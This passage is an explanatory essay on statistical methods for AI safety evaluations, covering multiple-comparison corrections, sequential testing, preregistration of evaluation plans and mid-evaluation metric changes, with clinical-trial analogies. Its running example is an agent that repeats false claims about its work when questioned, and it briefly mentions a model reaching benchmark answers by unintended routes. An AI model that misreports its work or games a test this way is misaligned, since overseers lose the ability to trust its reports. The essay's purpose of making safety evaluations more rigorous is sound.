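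The FDA gives an example in which the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The drug company can't claim the second result, because ignoring the failed first test would bring back the multiplicity problem. Trialists often order endpoints by clinical importance or by chance of success, and in a safety evaluation those two orders may conflict. A company that tests persistence last still controls its false claims, but a failure on persistence then can't block any other claim.

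Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of metrics. Suppose the plan makes the judge rate and the human rate primary and requires both to pass at 5%. Their p-values are 0.011 and 0.034, so both pass, and the company may test the other three metrics with Holm at the full 5%. The false-success rate passes at the 0.0167 threshold, mean severity passes at 0.025 and persistence fails, which leaves four findings. If persistence had also been primary, the company could not have tested the remaining metrics and would have had no findings.

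A looser gate allows the company to test the remaining metrics if any primary metric passes. Suppose the judge rate and persistence are primary, each tested at a 2.5% significance level, and only the judge rate passes. The company then uses that 2.5% to test the other three metrics with Holm's method. The false-success rate meets the first threshold of 0.0083, but mean severity misses the next one, 0.0125, so the company keeps two findings, the judge rate and the false-success rate.

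The plan can also split the 5% unequally, as CAPRICORN, a heart drug trial, did between two primary endpoints. The company might give 3% to the judge rate and 0.5% to each of the others. The judge rate and the false-success rate then pass. In what the FDA calls the graphical approach, when a metric passes, its share moves to another metric along arrows drawn in the plan. If the judge rate's 3% goes to the human rate, the human rate passes at 3.5%. That 3.5% can then go to mean severity, which passes at 4%, giving the company four findings. If the judge rate's arrow points to persistence instead, persistence still fails and the company has only two findings. A company that draws the arrows after seeing the p-values can choose the ones that give four.

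### Which mistake needs a correction

Drug regulators mostly worry about approving a drug that doesn't work. The equivalent mistake in AI is calling an unsafe model safe. Whether running more tests makes that mistake more likely depends on how the evaluators combine the results.

Evaluators don't need to correct for multiple tests if they call a model safe only when it passes all of them. Suppose there are five tests, and each gives a model that is unsafe in the respect it measures at most a 5% chance of passing. A model that is unsafe in just one respect still has to pass that test, so its chance of being wrongly called safe is at most 5%. If it is unsafe in two respects and the tests are independent, the chance is at most 0.25%. The FDA takes the same view of co-primary endpoints, all of which a drug has to meet. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the headache and the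 patient's most bothersome other symptom.

This rule makes safe models more likely to fail. If each test has 90% power and the tests are independent, a model that is safe in all five respects passes with a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%. Raising that to 90% requires about 97.9% power per test, which takes 58% more runs. For the comparison of persistence rates with a one-point margin, the number of runs per agent rises from about 3,360 to about 5,310. Testing each endpoint at a 6% or 7% significance level would take fewer runs, but the FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on each one.

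If a model needs to pass only one of five tests, a model that is unsafe on all five metrics has up to a 23% chance of being called safe. A company that runs five deception tests and announces the best result is following this rule, though few evaluators would write it down. The rule requires a correction, and testing each metric at the 1% level brings the chance back to 5%.

Other tests are meant to detect hazards, such as a new agent deceiving more than the old one. Correcting these tests for multiple comparisons works against safety because it makes a real hazard easier to miss. If a one-sided test has 80% power at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction for five tests (1% level) reduces its power to 56%, and a correction for twenty (0.25% level) reduces it to 37%. A developer could therefore make real hazards harder to detect just by adding irrelevant metrics to the list.

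| Rule | Mistake that correction prevents | Effect of correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Safe if all five tests pass | None, since a false "safe" already stays at or below 5% | More safe models fail |
| Safe if any test passes | Calling an unsafe model safe | Brings the chance from 23% down to 5% |
| Improved if any metric improves | Claiming an improvement that isn't real | Brings the chance from 23% down to 5% |
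| Alarm if any test finds more harm | Raising a false alarm | More real hazards go unnoticed |

Some claims combine these rules. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for comparing how much computation models use in different languages, allows an unqualified claim of greater efficiency only if at least one measure of computation falls, no other measure rises beyond a fixed margin, and accuracy drops by less than 2 points. The first condition, unlike the second, needs a correction because any one of several measures can satisfy it. The plan uses a single set of confidence intervals for both conditions, wide enough that all of them should contain their true values at once 95% of the time.

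Published limits need adjusting even when the verdict doesn't. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes an all-must-pass rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and notes that several separate 95% limits don't add up to a joint 95% guarantee. A company that publishes five ceilings on failure rates and wants 95% confidence that all five hold has to compute each at 99%. For a ceiling of 1%, that raises the number of failure-free runs each test needs from 299 to 459.

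### Correlated metrics and many models

Bonferroni and Holm are valid for correlated metrics but can be needlessly strict. In the extreme case of five copies of the same metric, Bonferroni holds the chance of a false finding at 1% when the plan allowed 5%.

Resampling adapts the threshold to the data. The evaluators take the two transcripts for each task, swap the agents' labels at random and recompute all five p-values. They do this 10,000 times and record the smallest p-value each time. Because the labels are random, any small p-value is due to chance, so the evaluators set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the recorded values. The threshold is about 0.01 for five independent metrics and 0.05 for five identical ones. The FDA warns that such methods usually need large samples and rest on assumptions that are hard to verify.

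The Hochberg procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. With two p-values of 0.040 and 0.045, neither result is significant under Holm, because 0.040 is above 0.025, but both are significant under Hochberg, because 0.045 is below 0.05. In the five-metric example, two results are significant under either procedure. According to the FDA, Hochberg's error rate can exceed the intended level when metrics are negatively correlated. Safety metrics could be correlated this way, since a model that refuses more requests will tend to give fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals.

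Comparing every pair of k models takes k(k - 1)/2 tests, so the number of tests grows quickly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models on a test of 14,042 questions and applies the Holm correction to all 36 pairs, although it highlights only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps are not significant, even with so many questions. If the plan is only to test whether each of eight models is worse than one reference model, there are eight tests, and correcting for 36 would be too strict.

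A correction across models also can't protect against changes in scoring. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures the medical information models leave out, registered a Holm correction across six models and published a table of its departures from the plan. The plan excluded empty answers, but the main analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty answers an omission score of 4. Under the registered scoring, every model except GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08) exceeded the threshold for omissions.

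An effect can stay significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and still be small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a drop of 0.8 points that remained significant after the Holm correction, although it was within the study's 2-point margin for "no real difference".

### What belongs in the family

Every correction depends on which tests the evaluators count together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper audits a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user objects. The audit moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question. One small model then gave in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The p-value for the difference between the two models was 0.0059.

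| Tests in the family | Holm threshold for this result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 main tests | 0.0167 | Significant |
| 13 tests in the instruction experiment | 0.0042 | Not significant |
| All 41 tests in the paper | 0.0021 | Not significant |

Gupta and colleagues publish all three verdicts and adopt the first. They argue that a correction should cover separate claims, and that counting replications and control tests would penalize researchers for checking their own work. This is a good argument, and the finding would survive even if up to five weaker results were added to the family of six main tests. But researchers who choose the family after seeing the p-values can choose it to get the verdict they want, so the argument carries more weight in a plan dated before the results.

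Researchers can register a correction for multiple tests and still fail to apply it correctly. Cochran (2026) discloses two such errors in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, which tried to reproduce a finding that models are more often right when their uncertainty falls at every step of their reasoning. The plan specified a Holm correction, but the analysis code left it out. An earlier revision of the paper then applied it to sixteen tests instead of the registered family. Using the registered family changed no verdicts, because even the closest p-value was below its threshold by a factor of roughly a thousand.

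Cochran also kept a prediction of "no association" out of the Holm family. This was sensible because correction makes non-significant results more common, which would have made that prediction easier to support.

### Looking while the runs accumulate

Multiplicity also arises when evaluators test a single metric repeatedly. Suppose two agents are equally honest, and evaluators compare them on up to 500 tasks, computing a p-value after every 100 and stopping if it falls below 0.05. The evaluators have about a 14% chance of wrongly finding a difference. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes the earlier data, but it rises with more looks.

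Clinical trialists plan in advance when they will look at the data and divide the 5% false-positive rate among those looks. With five looks, the Pocock method uses a p-value threshold of about 0.016 each time. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold is about 0.000005 at the first look and 0.041 at the last, so a trial stops early only for overwhelming evidence and loses little statistical power from the earlier looks.

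Evaluators who want to check the results after every run can use methods that stay valid no matter when testing stops. *CELEUS* (2026) builds such a method for language models from e-processes, which are running scores of the evidence against a hypothesis. A simple version can test whether a failure rate is below 1%. The evaluator starts with a score of 1. After each run, they multiply the score by the probability of the result at a failure rate of 0.1%, divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. A clean run multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

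This takes 332 clean runs, compared with 299 for a fixed-length test, but the evaluator can continue after a failure. With one failure, the score reaches 20 after 586 clean runs, whereas the fixed-length test would have failed. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that sequential evaluations are harder to reproduce, because the stopping point depends on the results and a repeat may stop at a different point.

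Bayesian statisticians see less of a problem with checking the data repeatedly. They start from a prior, a distribution showing how plausible each possible failure rate is, and update it with the data to get a posterior. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. This holds only if the model behaves consistently during the evaluation and the tasks come in random order. A Bayesian who stops once the posterior looks favourable can still make false claims in more than 5% of cases where nothing has changed. *Knowing When to Stop* instead ends the evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it is favourable.

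### Hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model replaces separate tests with one model of all the results. The analyst assumes that the true values vary around a common average and estimates that average and the variation from the data. The analyst then moves each estimate towards the average, moving noisy estimates the furthest.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests on average across twenty categories, but to 8% in one category, with a standard error of 3 points. If true rates differ between categories with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate for that category becomes

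2 + (8 - 2) × 1² / (1² + 3²) = 2.6%

If they differ by 3 points, the adjusted figure is 5%. The adjustment stops analysts from reading too much into extreme results that arose by chance, but it can also hide a real hazard in a single category, so a safety report should include the unadjusted 8% as well.

In the five-metric example, a hierarchical model would be less conservative than any of the corrections. The p-values correspond to improvements of 1.3 to 2.9 standard errors, a spread no wider than chance alone would produce. If the metrics were independent and equally precise on a common scale, the model would pull all five estimates towards an improvement of about 2.2 standard errors, including the persistence rate, which wasn't significant under any other procedure. But metrics from the same transcripts aren't independent, and persistence may differ from the others for reasons other than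 chance.

The FDA is open to Bayesian analyses if the drug company agrees with it early on the prior and the criterion for success. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the usual form of that criterion:

Pr(d > a | data) ≥ c

Here d is the effect, a is the smallest effect that matters, and c is the required certainty. For example, the company could claim success if the data give at least a 95% probability that deception fell by more than 1 point. It would have to fix a, c and the prior beforehand.

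### The dispute over adjusting at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers shouldn't routinely adjust for multiple comparisons. He wrote that adjustment treats chance as the first explanation for any finding, while science presumes that nature follows regular laws. Adjustment also reduces false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. Other critics find it absurd that measuring a second metric should weaken the evidence about the first.

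Defenders of adjustment reply that a release decision is different from a search for leads. If any of five results would let a company announce a safer agent, the company is more likely to make a false announcement, and customers will act on it. Practice is still far from settled. The economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in their *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, welcomed the FDA's guidance for bringing clarity to a field that had become "quite confused (and confusing!)".

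For safety evaluations, the defenders of adjustment are right about favourable claims that rest on any one of several results. Rothman's argument is stronger for alarms, because missing a hazard usually does more harm than following a false lead, and AI evaluators can rerun a test cheaply. Suppose they run five independent alarm tests at an uncorrected 5% significance level, then repeat any test that raises an alarm, using fresh tasks and the same level. The chance that at least one false alarm survives both rounds is about 1.2%. If the first round has 80% power and the second 95%, they detect 76% of real increases on a given metric, compared with 56% under a one-round Bonferroni correction. The second round needs about 1.75 times as many runs per metric, but only for the metrics that raised an alarm.

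## Writing and registering the evaluation plan

Holm's correction protects against false findings only if the evaluators list their tests before they see the results. They also need to choose the primary metric, the margin and how to treat refusals beforehand. Evaluators therefore write these choices into a plan and register it before the first run.

Two recent proposals set out what the plan should contain. Vaccaro offers a template for experiments with AI agents. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, then add the final report and explain every departure from the plan at the end of the sixth. Vaccaro's template is stricter about technical settings, while PREP-Eval covers purpose in more detail, such as why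 the evaluators chose a method and what would count as success.

### The plan, field by field

The company with the supposedly more honest agent might register the following plan. The numbers are invented, but the endpoint and the margin come from the earlier work on the persistence rate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new agent is no more likely than the old one to repeat a false statement about its work when the user questions it |
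| Primary endpoint | Difference in persistence rate over 3,400 office and programming tasks, which each agent attempts once |
| Model versions | Old agent: the build now on sale. New agent: the build approved for release, with the hash of its weights added before the first run |
| Prompts | Attached word for word: standard instructions, tasks and the simulated user's questions |
| Sampling settings | Product defaults, with a limit of 60 minutes per task |
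| Retries | One repeat if the company's own equipment fails, none after a refusal or an error by the agent |
| Grader | A named version of the judge model, with its prompt attached. Human readers who don't know which agent is which check every flagged conversation and 300 others, but the judge's verdict is primary |
| Exclusions | Tasks on which the equipment fails twice, for both agents. If there are more than 34, the result is unscoreable |
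| Decision rule | Make the claim if the one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase is below 1 percentage point and the judge catches at least 45 of 50 planted deceptions |
| Pilot history | Six wordings of the user's question, tried with the old agent on 40 tasks that the evaluation won't reuse. The evaluators chose the clearest wording and have not yet run the new agent |
| Reported whatever happens | All five metrics for both agents, refusal rates, repeated runs, and disagreements between the readers and the judge |

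The plan has to identify model versions exactly. Vaccaro wants an identifier such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4". For a model accessed over the internet, she also wants the date of access, because providers can change a model without changing its name. A company testing its own agent has a different problem, because it produces many builds. If it tests five builds that are all truly 1 point worse than the old agent, and chooses which to release after seeing the results, the chance that at least one passes can reach 23%.

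The plan includes the pilot history because the registered prompt may have been chosen for its results in unregistered trials. Vaccaro asks how many wordings the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen wordings isn't misconduct, but readers should know about it. Piloting only on the old agent doesn't fully solve the problem. If the evaluators chose the question that the old agent failed most often, the new agent would look better by comparison, so the plan also has to explain why they chose it.

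The last field in Vaccaro's template prevents selective reporting of robustness checks. Researchers who intend to try several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards.

PREP-Eval is looser in two places. It schedules pilot tests after registration, with any changes documented. It also lets evaluators explore the full data and adjust the analysis plan before they run the planned analysis. At that point they can see which metric favours the new agent. The protocol requires them to explain the change in the final report, which is better than not disclosing it, but the adjusted analysis is then exploratory. Carro and colleagues intend the plan to be open to revision. They also see a use for it outside science, as the list of requirements in a contract with an evaluator.

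A complete evaluation plan can still specify a faulty test. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) started with a small language model tuned on research about ageing. A harness is everything around a fixed model that affects its score, including prompts, retry rules and the code that reads its answers. An automated search found a harness that seemed to rescue the model's performance, and the gain held up on fresh questions. An audit then showed that the software had been sending the model the reference answer to each question, presented as one of the model's own earlier replies. Replication couldn't reveal the error because it was present in every call, but checking the actual inputs and comparing the results with trivial baselines did.

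Baselines belong in the plan for the same reason. In a later study by Xu and Chen, two harnesses raised a larger model's accuracy by 34 points over its ordinary setting, to 54.0% and 54.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%. The deception evaluation has the same problem, because a judge that never flags anything classifies 98% of conversations correctly when the persistence rate is 2%. The decision rule includes planted deceptions to catch such a judge.

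### Plans in stages

Evaluators can't always settle every detail at the start, because they may not know how hard the tasks are for the agent or how often the old agent deceives. Vaccaro's template allows a staged plan, in which researchers make later choices by following rules they wrote earlier. In her example, researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and take harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

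The company could set its sample size by putting the formula in the plan, with an instruction to fill in the old agent's persistence rate from a pilot. If that rate is 2%, the evaluation needs about 3,360 tasks per agent, and if it is 3%, about 4,990. Because the rule uses only the old agent's results, the company can't use it to favour the new one. Writing "We will adjust the sample size if necessary" would instead leave the decision to whoever has seen the data.

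Naming the model in advance would be needlessly restrictive in predictive research. Someone predicting an outcome from survey answers, for example, will usually try many kinds of model and keep whichever predicts best. Jessica Hullman's *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a protocol she developed with Jake Hofman and others, in which researchers register twice. Before training, they fix the prediction problem, the variables, how the dataset is built, the metrics and the baselines. After training and tuning, but before opening the test data, they register the final model and how they trained it.

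Early registration matters because a vague goal can turn into an easy one. Hullman gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that only predicts whether a post will get at least 10 shares can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of shares explains about 35% of the variation. Researchers could use either result to claim that sharing is predictable, or that it isn't.

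Hofman, Hullman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the protocol to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey. Several needed reminders to be specific about their metrics. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students what they would have done if their test score had been disappointing. Three described steps that would have invalidated the result unless fully reported, such as retuning the model and trying the test data again, even though they had just heard an explanation of why they shouldn't do this. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the answers suggest that the second registration addresses a real habit.

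Evaluators can use the same two steps to develop a judge. The company would first register the claim, the metric and the source of the tasks. It could then rewrite the judge's prompt as often as it liked on one set of conversations. It would freeze and register the final prompt before running the agents on the remaining tasks.

Splitting the tasks is now standard advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. It calls reporting results on the tuning data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Those shares would suit the company badly, because it would need between about 11,300 and 17,000 tasks in total to keep 3,400 for the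 final run. But the guidance describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and considers the absolute size of each set more important, so a company measuring a rare behaviour can reasonably use a few hundred tasks for tuning and keep the rest for the final run.

### How readers can check the date

A plan kept only on the company's own server proves little, because the company could edit it after seeing the results. The simplest remedy is a public register. Vaccaro recommends OSF Registries, which belongs to the nonprofit Center for Open Science and holds more than 100,000 registrations from many fields. It keeps a dated copy of each plan that researchers can't quietly replace.

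If the company doesn't want to publish the plan yet, it can publish the file's hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same string. When the company releases the plan, readers can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

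The hash hides the plan only if outsiders can't guess what is in it. If they knew everything except the margin, they could hash the plan with margins of 0.5, 1 and 2 points and see which string matched. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string r to the file before hashing it:

published string = SHA-256(r followed by the plan)

It keeps r secret until it releases the plan.

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed but not when someone wrote it. To help show the date, the company can send the hash to a time-stamping service, which signs it together with the current time, so readers rely on the service's clock. Many researchers instead point to a commit, a saved version in their code repository. A commit contains a hash and a time, but the time comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. If the repository is private, outsiders also can't tell when the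 author first shared the commit.

Xu and Chen report that they froze the first of their four studies at 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026, and they registered the fourth on the OSF. In the fourth study, they failed to commit one set of hashes before the first call of the replication run, so they reported all of its results as descriptive, although they had planned them as tests.

Even a perfect time stamp proves only that the plan existed by a certain moment, not that it was written before the results were known. Clinical trials are hard to backdate because hospitals record when each patient joined, but an AI evaluator could run all the tasks in the morning, then write and register the plan that afternoon. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to attest that they haven't started collecting data. She admits that this doesn't guarantee compliance, but researchers who had already started would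 have to lie about it rather than just leave it out.

Stronger proof requires a model or test tasks that the evaluators couldn't have had when they wrote the plan. Xu and Chen cite a 2026 study by Thomas and colleagues that confirmed its findings on the first suitable model released after the plan, and they call this a stronger standard than their own. Outside evaluators can use this method, but a company testing a model it has had for months can't. The company could instead ask an outside body to write the test tasks and release them only after receiving the plan.

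Even with valid hashes and dates, a company could time-stamp five secret plans, each with a different primary metric, and later disclose only the one whose metric improved. To detect this, readers need a complete list of the plans the company filed, which only a register or an outside custodian can provide.

### Plans that would reveal dangerous tests

To register a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, a developer would have to disclose the questions and the scoring rubric, and a good rubric comes close to listing the steps that matter. Publishing harmless test questions is a milder problem, because later models may learn them in training. The international network's guidance mentions keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk.

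The developer can seal only the prompts and the rubric and publish the rest of the plan: the claim, the number of tasks, the range of possible scores, the threshold, the exclusions and the decision rule. If Anthropic had done this for its test of Claude Opus 4, readers would have known whether a score of 125% was possible.

The sealed part of the plan needs a custodian, and suitable ones are starting to appear. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR sees such material and publishes its conclusions. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to hold no equity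 in the company they assess. Both would be sensible requirements for a custodian of plans.

A sealed copy held by such a body would settle most questions about timing. The custodian would have to announce how many plans it had received and when, and later report whether the company followed them. Readers would still have to trust the custodian's judgement of the hidden prompts. A bigger weakness is that an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to report that the company ignored its plan. The arrangement would be much more convincing if the company couldn't end the custodian's access after a bad report.

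In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a register for the whole field. Researchers would submit their protocols in advance, and a linked journal would guarantee to publish the results, including failures, which would save others from repeating dead ends. Scher also warned that if the register left out hazardous experiments, the gaps might show a novice where to look. If it included them, researchers might feel obliged to publish a dangerous result, and withdrawing a registered study would itself be informative. He noted that the argument about gaps may be too broad, because it counts against any clear overview of the field.

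Scher concluded that the register probably wasn't a very good idea. His main reasons were practical, including that it would need competent reviewers' time and most researchers would have to take part. He thought small grants for writing up negative results might bring some of the same benefits. A register limited to tests that support a developer's safety claims would avoid some of these practical problems, because it would involve a few large companies that already employ people to write reports.

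### Does registration change results?

In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and the later trials had all registered their primary outcomes.

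Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations and found that the share of placebo-controlled trials hadn't changed and that industry funding was unrelated to success. But comparing two periods can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and researchers may have already found the treatments with large effects. The later trials' other results do point to registration. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one, which their investigators could have presented as the main result if they hadn't registered a primary outcome.

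Before anyone collects data for a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles from the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Some of the gap may exist because many registered reports repeat earlier studies that researchers already doubted. Still, a 96% success rate is barely credible for a field that often used small samples.

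Scheel's result can't be credited to the dated plan alone, because registered reports also remove the incentive to get a positive result. Plain preregistration has a weaker record. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they didn't have fewer positive results or smaller effects, although Vaccaro cites the comparison among the evidence that preregistration leads to both. Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz (2019) did find smaller effects in preregistered studies, with a median correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.36 in others, but they didn't match the two groups study by study.

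One likely reason for the weak record is that many researchers don't follow their plans and few readers check. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had no deviations from their plans. Among the other 25, the researchers disclosed every deviation in one study and none in nine. The deviations mostly concerned sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analysis, which are also the easiest choices for an AI evaluator to change.

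The evidence supports having AI evaluators register their plans and commit to publishing, and having someone compare the report with the plan. It gives little reason to expect much benefit from registration if nobody looks at the plan again.

### Arguments against registering

Horton and colleagues argue that cheap reruns make registration pointless. Their argument is strongest when the model and prompts are public, because a sceptic's rerun is then better evidence than the original researcher's plan. But low cost also makes registration easier. A company that has explored its data freely can write down its most interesting finding, generate new tasks and test the finding on them the same afternoon, whereas heart researchers would need years and a new grant to do the same.

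Open code can't replace a plan, because it doesn't show how many versions the researchers tried first. Vaccaro's template still includes a request for open code, so that others can check the numbers.

A harder objection is that dishonest researchers can search first and register afterwards. One of Hofman's students repeatedly raised this, and Hullman agrees that registration is ultimately an honour system. She worries that readers will treat it as a certificate of quality. Vaccaro replies that a false pilot history is riskier than an omission, especially if the researchers also have to share their raw outputs. This is true, but it mainly protects readers from researchers' self-deception and carelessness. Readers also need the outside custodian or the fresh tasks when a company has a lot of money at stake.

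Registration could also discourage exploration, which has led to some of the most important discoveries about AI models. Another of Hofman's students realised that his own earlier work on the behaviour of transformers, the type of network behind language models, would have been hard to register because he hadn't known what he was looking for. Vaccaro's template doesn't restrict such work as long as the researchers label it exploratory. She adds that a surprising finding gains credibility if the researchers admit they didn't expect it and then confirm it in a registered study. The real drawbacks are that planning takes time and that researchers who follow a plan strictly may have to report an analysis they no longer think is the best one.

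Any single plan is arbitrary. A test with one wording of the user's question is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to other wordings, even if the company chose that wording early. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of prompts, models and settings, together with the rule for combining the results, such as an average or the worst case. The company could register five wordings and claim that the new agent is no more deceptive only if it passes with all five. The plan does not have to involve a significance test, and researchers can equally well register an estimate with its margin of error or a target for prediction.

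### What developers and institutes recommend

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, recommends how to design, run and report safety evaluations. It explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which is guidance for a $5 million grant programme, asks researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to treat needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers. Such definitions restrict an evaluator's choices only if they are set before the results are known.

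Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside AI companies try to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. This would work best if the claims were registered, because a developer couldn't then reword them after the evaluators found a counterexample. Vaccaro recommends that conferences ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why, and that funders consider making registration a condition of their grants.

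The international network comes closest to officially endorsing preregistration. The glossary of its guidance calls it best practice for AI evaluations, and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before the evaluators start setting up the model. Drafting the report first is useful because if the company had to write one announcement for a rise in the persistence rate and another for a fall, it would find out early whether it was willing to publish both. But the definition requires neither a copy outside the organisation nor an independent date, so a plan in an evaluator's own files would satisfy it. The guidance also excludes tests of how models tend to behave, which include deception evaluations.

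## Changing a metric after the evaluation has begun

Evaluators sometimes discover after the first runs that their registered plan was wrong. The judge model may misclassify transcripts, both agents may score too high for the test to separate them, or someone may notice a kind of deception that the plan didn't count. Evaluators who follow the plan anyway report a number they know is misleading, but if they change the metric, readers can't easily tell whether they did it to fix the test or to make the result look better.

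A change of metric is easier to believe if the people who made it had not yet seen the results, if they recorded when and why they made it, and if they still report the old metric. Clinical trialists can often meet all of these conditions. AI developers have the most trouble with the first, because they can run their own tests and see the results whenever they like.

### Good reasons for a change

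A broken grader is the clearest reason to change a metric after the evaluation has begun, but evaluators can still correct it unfairly. Suppose the judge again mistakes jokes for lies. It flags 110 of the new agent's conversations and 100 of the old agent's, and a fifth of the flags in each group are jokes. If the evaluators check only the new agent's flags, they remove 22 and report that the new agent deceives less, with 88 flags to the old agent's 100. If they check both agents' flags, the counts become 88 and 80, and the new agent still looks 10% worse. Evaluators have to check every conversation from both agents, including those the judge didn't flag, because it may also have mistaken lies for jokes.

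Anthropic corrected some scores in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 after publishing it. In March 2026, a month after publication, the company ran a better cheating detector over the results from BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. The detector flagged 3 more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes, and Anthropic lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The card's changelog gives both numbers, the date and the reason. For a version of the test in which several agents work together, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, as it did with the 3, the drop would have been almost four times as large. Both rules are defensible, so a plan should specify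 which one to use.

Saturation is a more doubtful reason to change a metric. If both agents refuse 99.9% of harmful requests, it makes sense to write harder requests, and reporting the old score as well takes little effort. But saturation can mean something different in a test of dangerous abilities. Developers use many of these tests to rule a danger out, on the reasoning that a model below the threshold is too weak to cause the harm. When a model scores above the threshold, the test still works, but the developer can no longer use it to rule out the danger, so replacing the test at this point also replaces an unwelcome result.

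A newly found hazard is a reason to add a metric but not to drop one. The people who add the metric don't need to be blinded to the results, because a developer rarely gains by inventing a danger in its own product. The report should still include the planned metrics, because otherwise the new finding could take the place of a failure that the developer would rather not discuss.

### Remdesivir: a change made blind

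ACTT-1 tested the antiviral drug remdesivir in hospital patients with Covid-19 in early 2020, when doctors knew little about the disease. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, a systematic review, traces the primary outcome through the public register. In February it was the patient's condition on day 15, measured on a seven-point scale. On 20 March the investigators switched to an eight-point scale, which ran from full activity at home to death. Two days later the trial's statisticians proposed a bigger change, which was to measure the time until recovery instead. Recovery was defined as the first day, within a 28-day period, when the patient had left hospital or was staying only for infection control.

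New reports from outside the trial prompted the change by suggesting that Covid-19 lasted longer than doctors had assumed. A single assessment on day 15 can't distinguish a patient who will recover on day 16 from one who will recover on day 27.

The trial had enrolled 72 of its eventual 1,062 patients when the statisticians proposed the change. They didn't know which patients were getting remdesivir and had seen no outcome data. The investigators finalised the change on 2 April, and the monitoring board reviewed the results on 27 April. The old primary outcome became the key secondary one.

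The final report, Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues' *Remdesivir for the treatment of Covid-19*, gives a median recovery time of 10 days with the drug and 15 with placebo. The rate of recovery was 1.29 times as high with remdesivir (95% interval 1.12 to 1.49). On the original outcome, the odds of being in a better condition on day 15 were 1.5 times as high (1.2 to 1.9). Because the two endpoints agree, a reader who distrusts the change can use the original one and still conclude that the drug helped. It is less clear whether remdesivir saved lives. By day 29, 11.4% of patients on the drug and 15.2% on placebo had died, but the interval for the hazard ratio, 0.52 to 1.03, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

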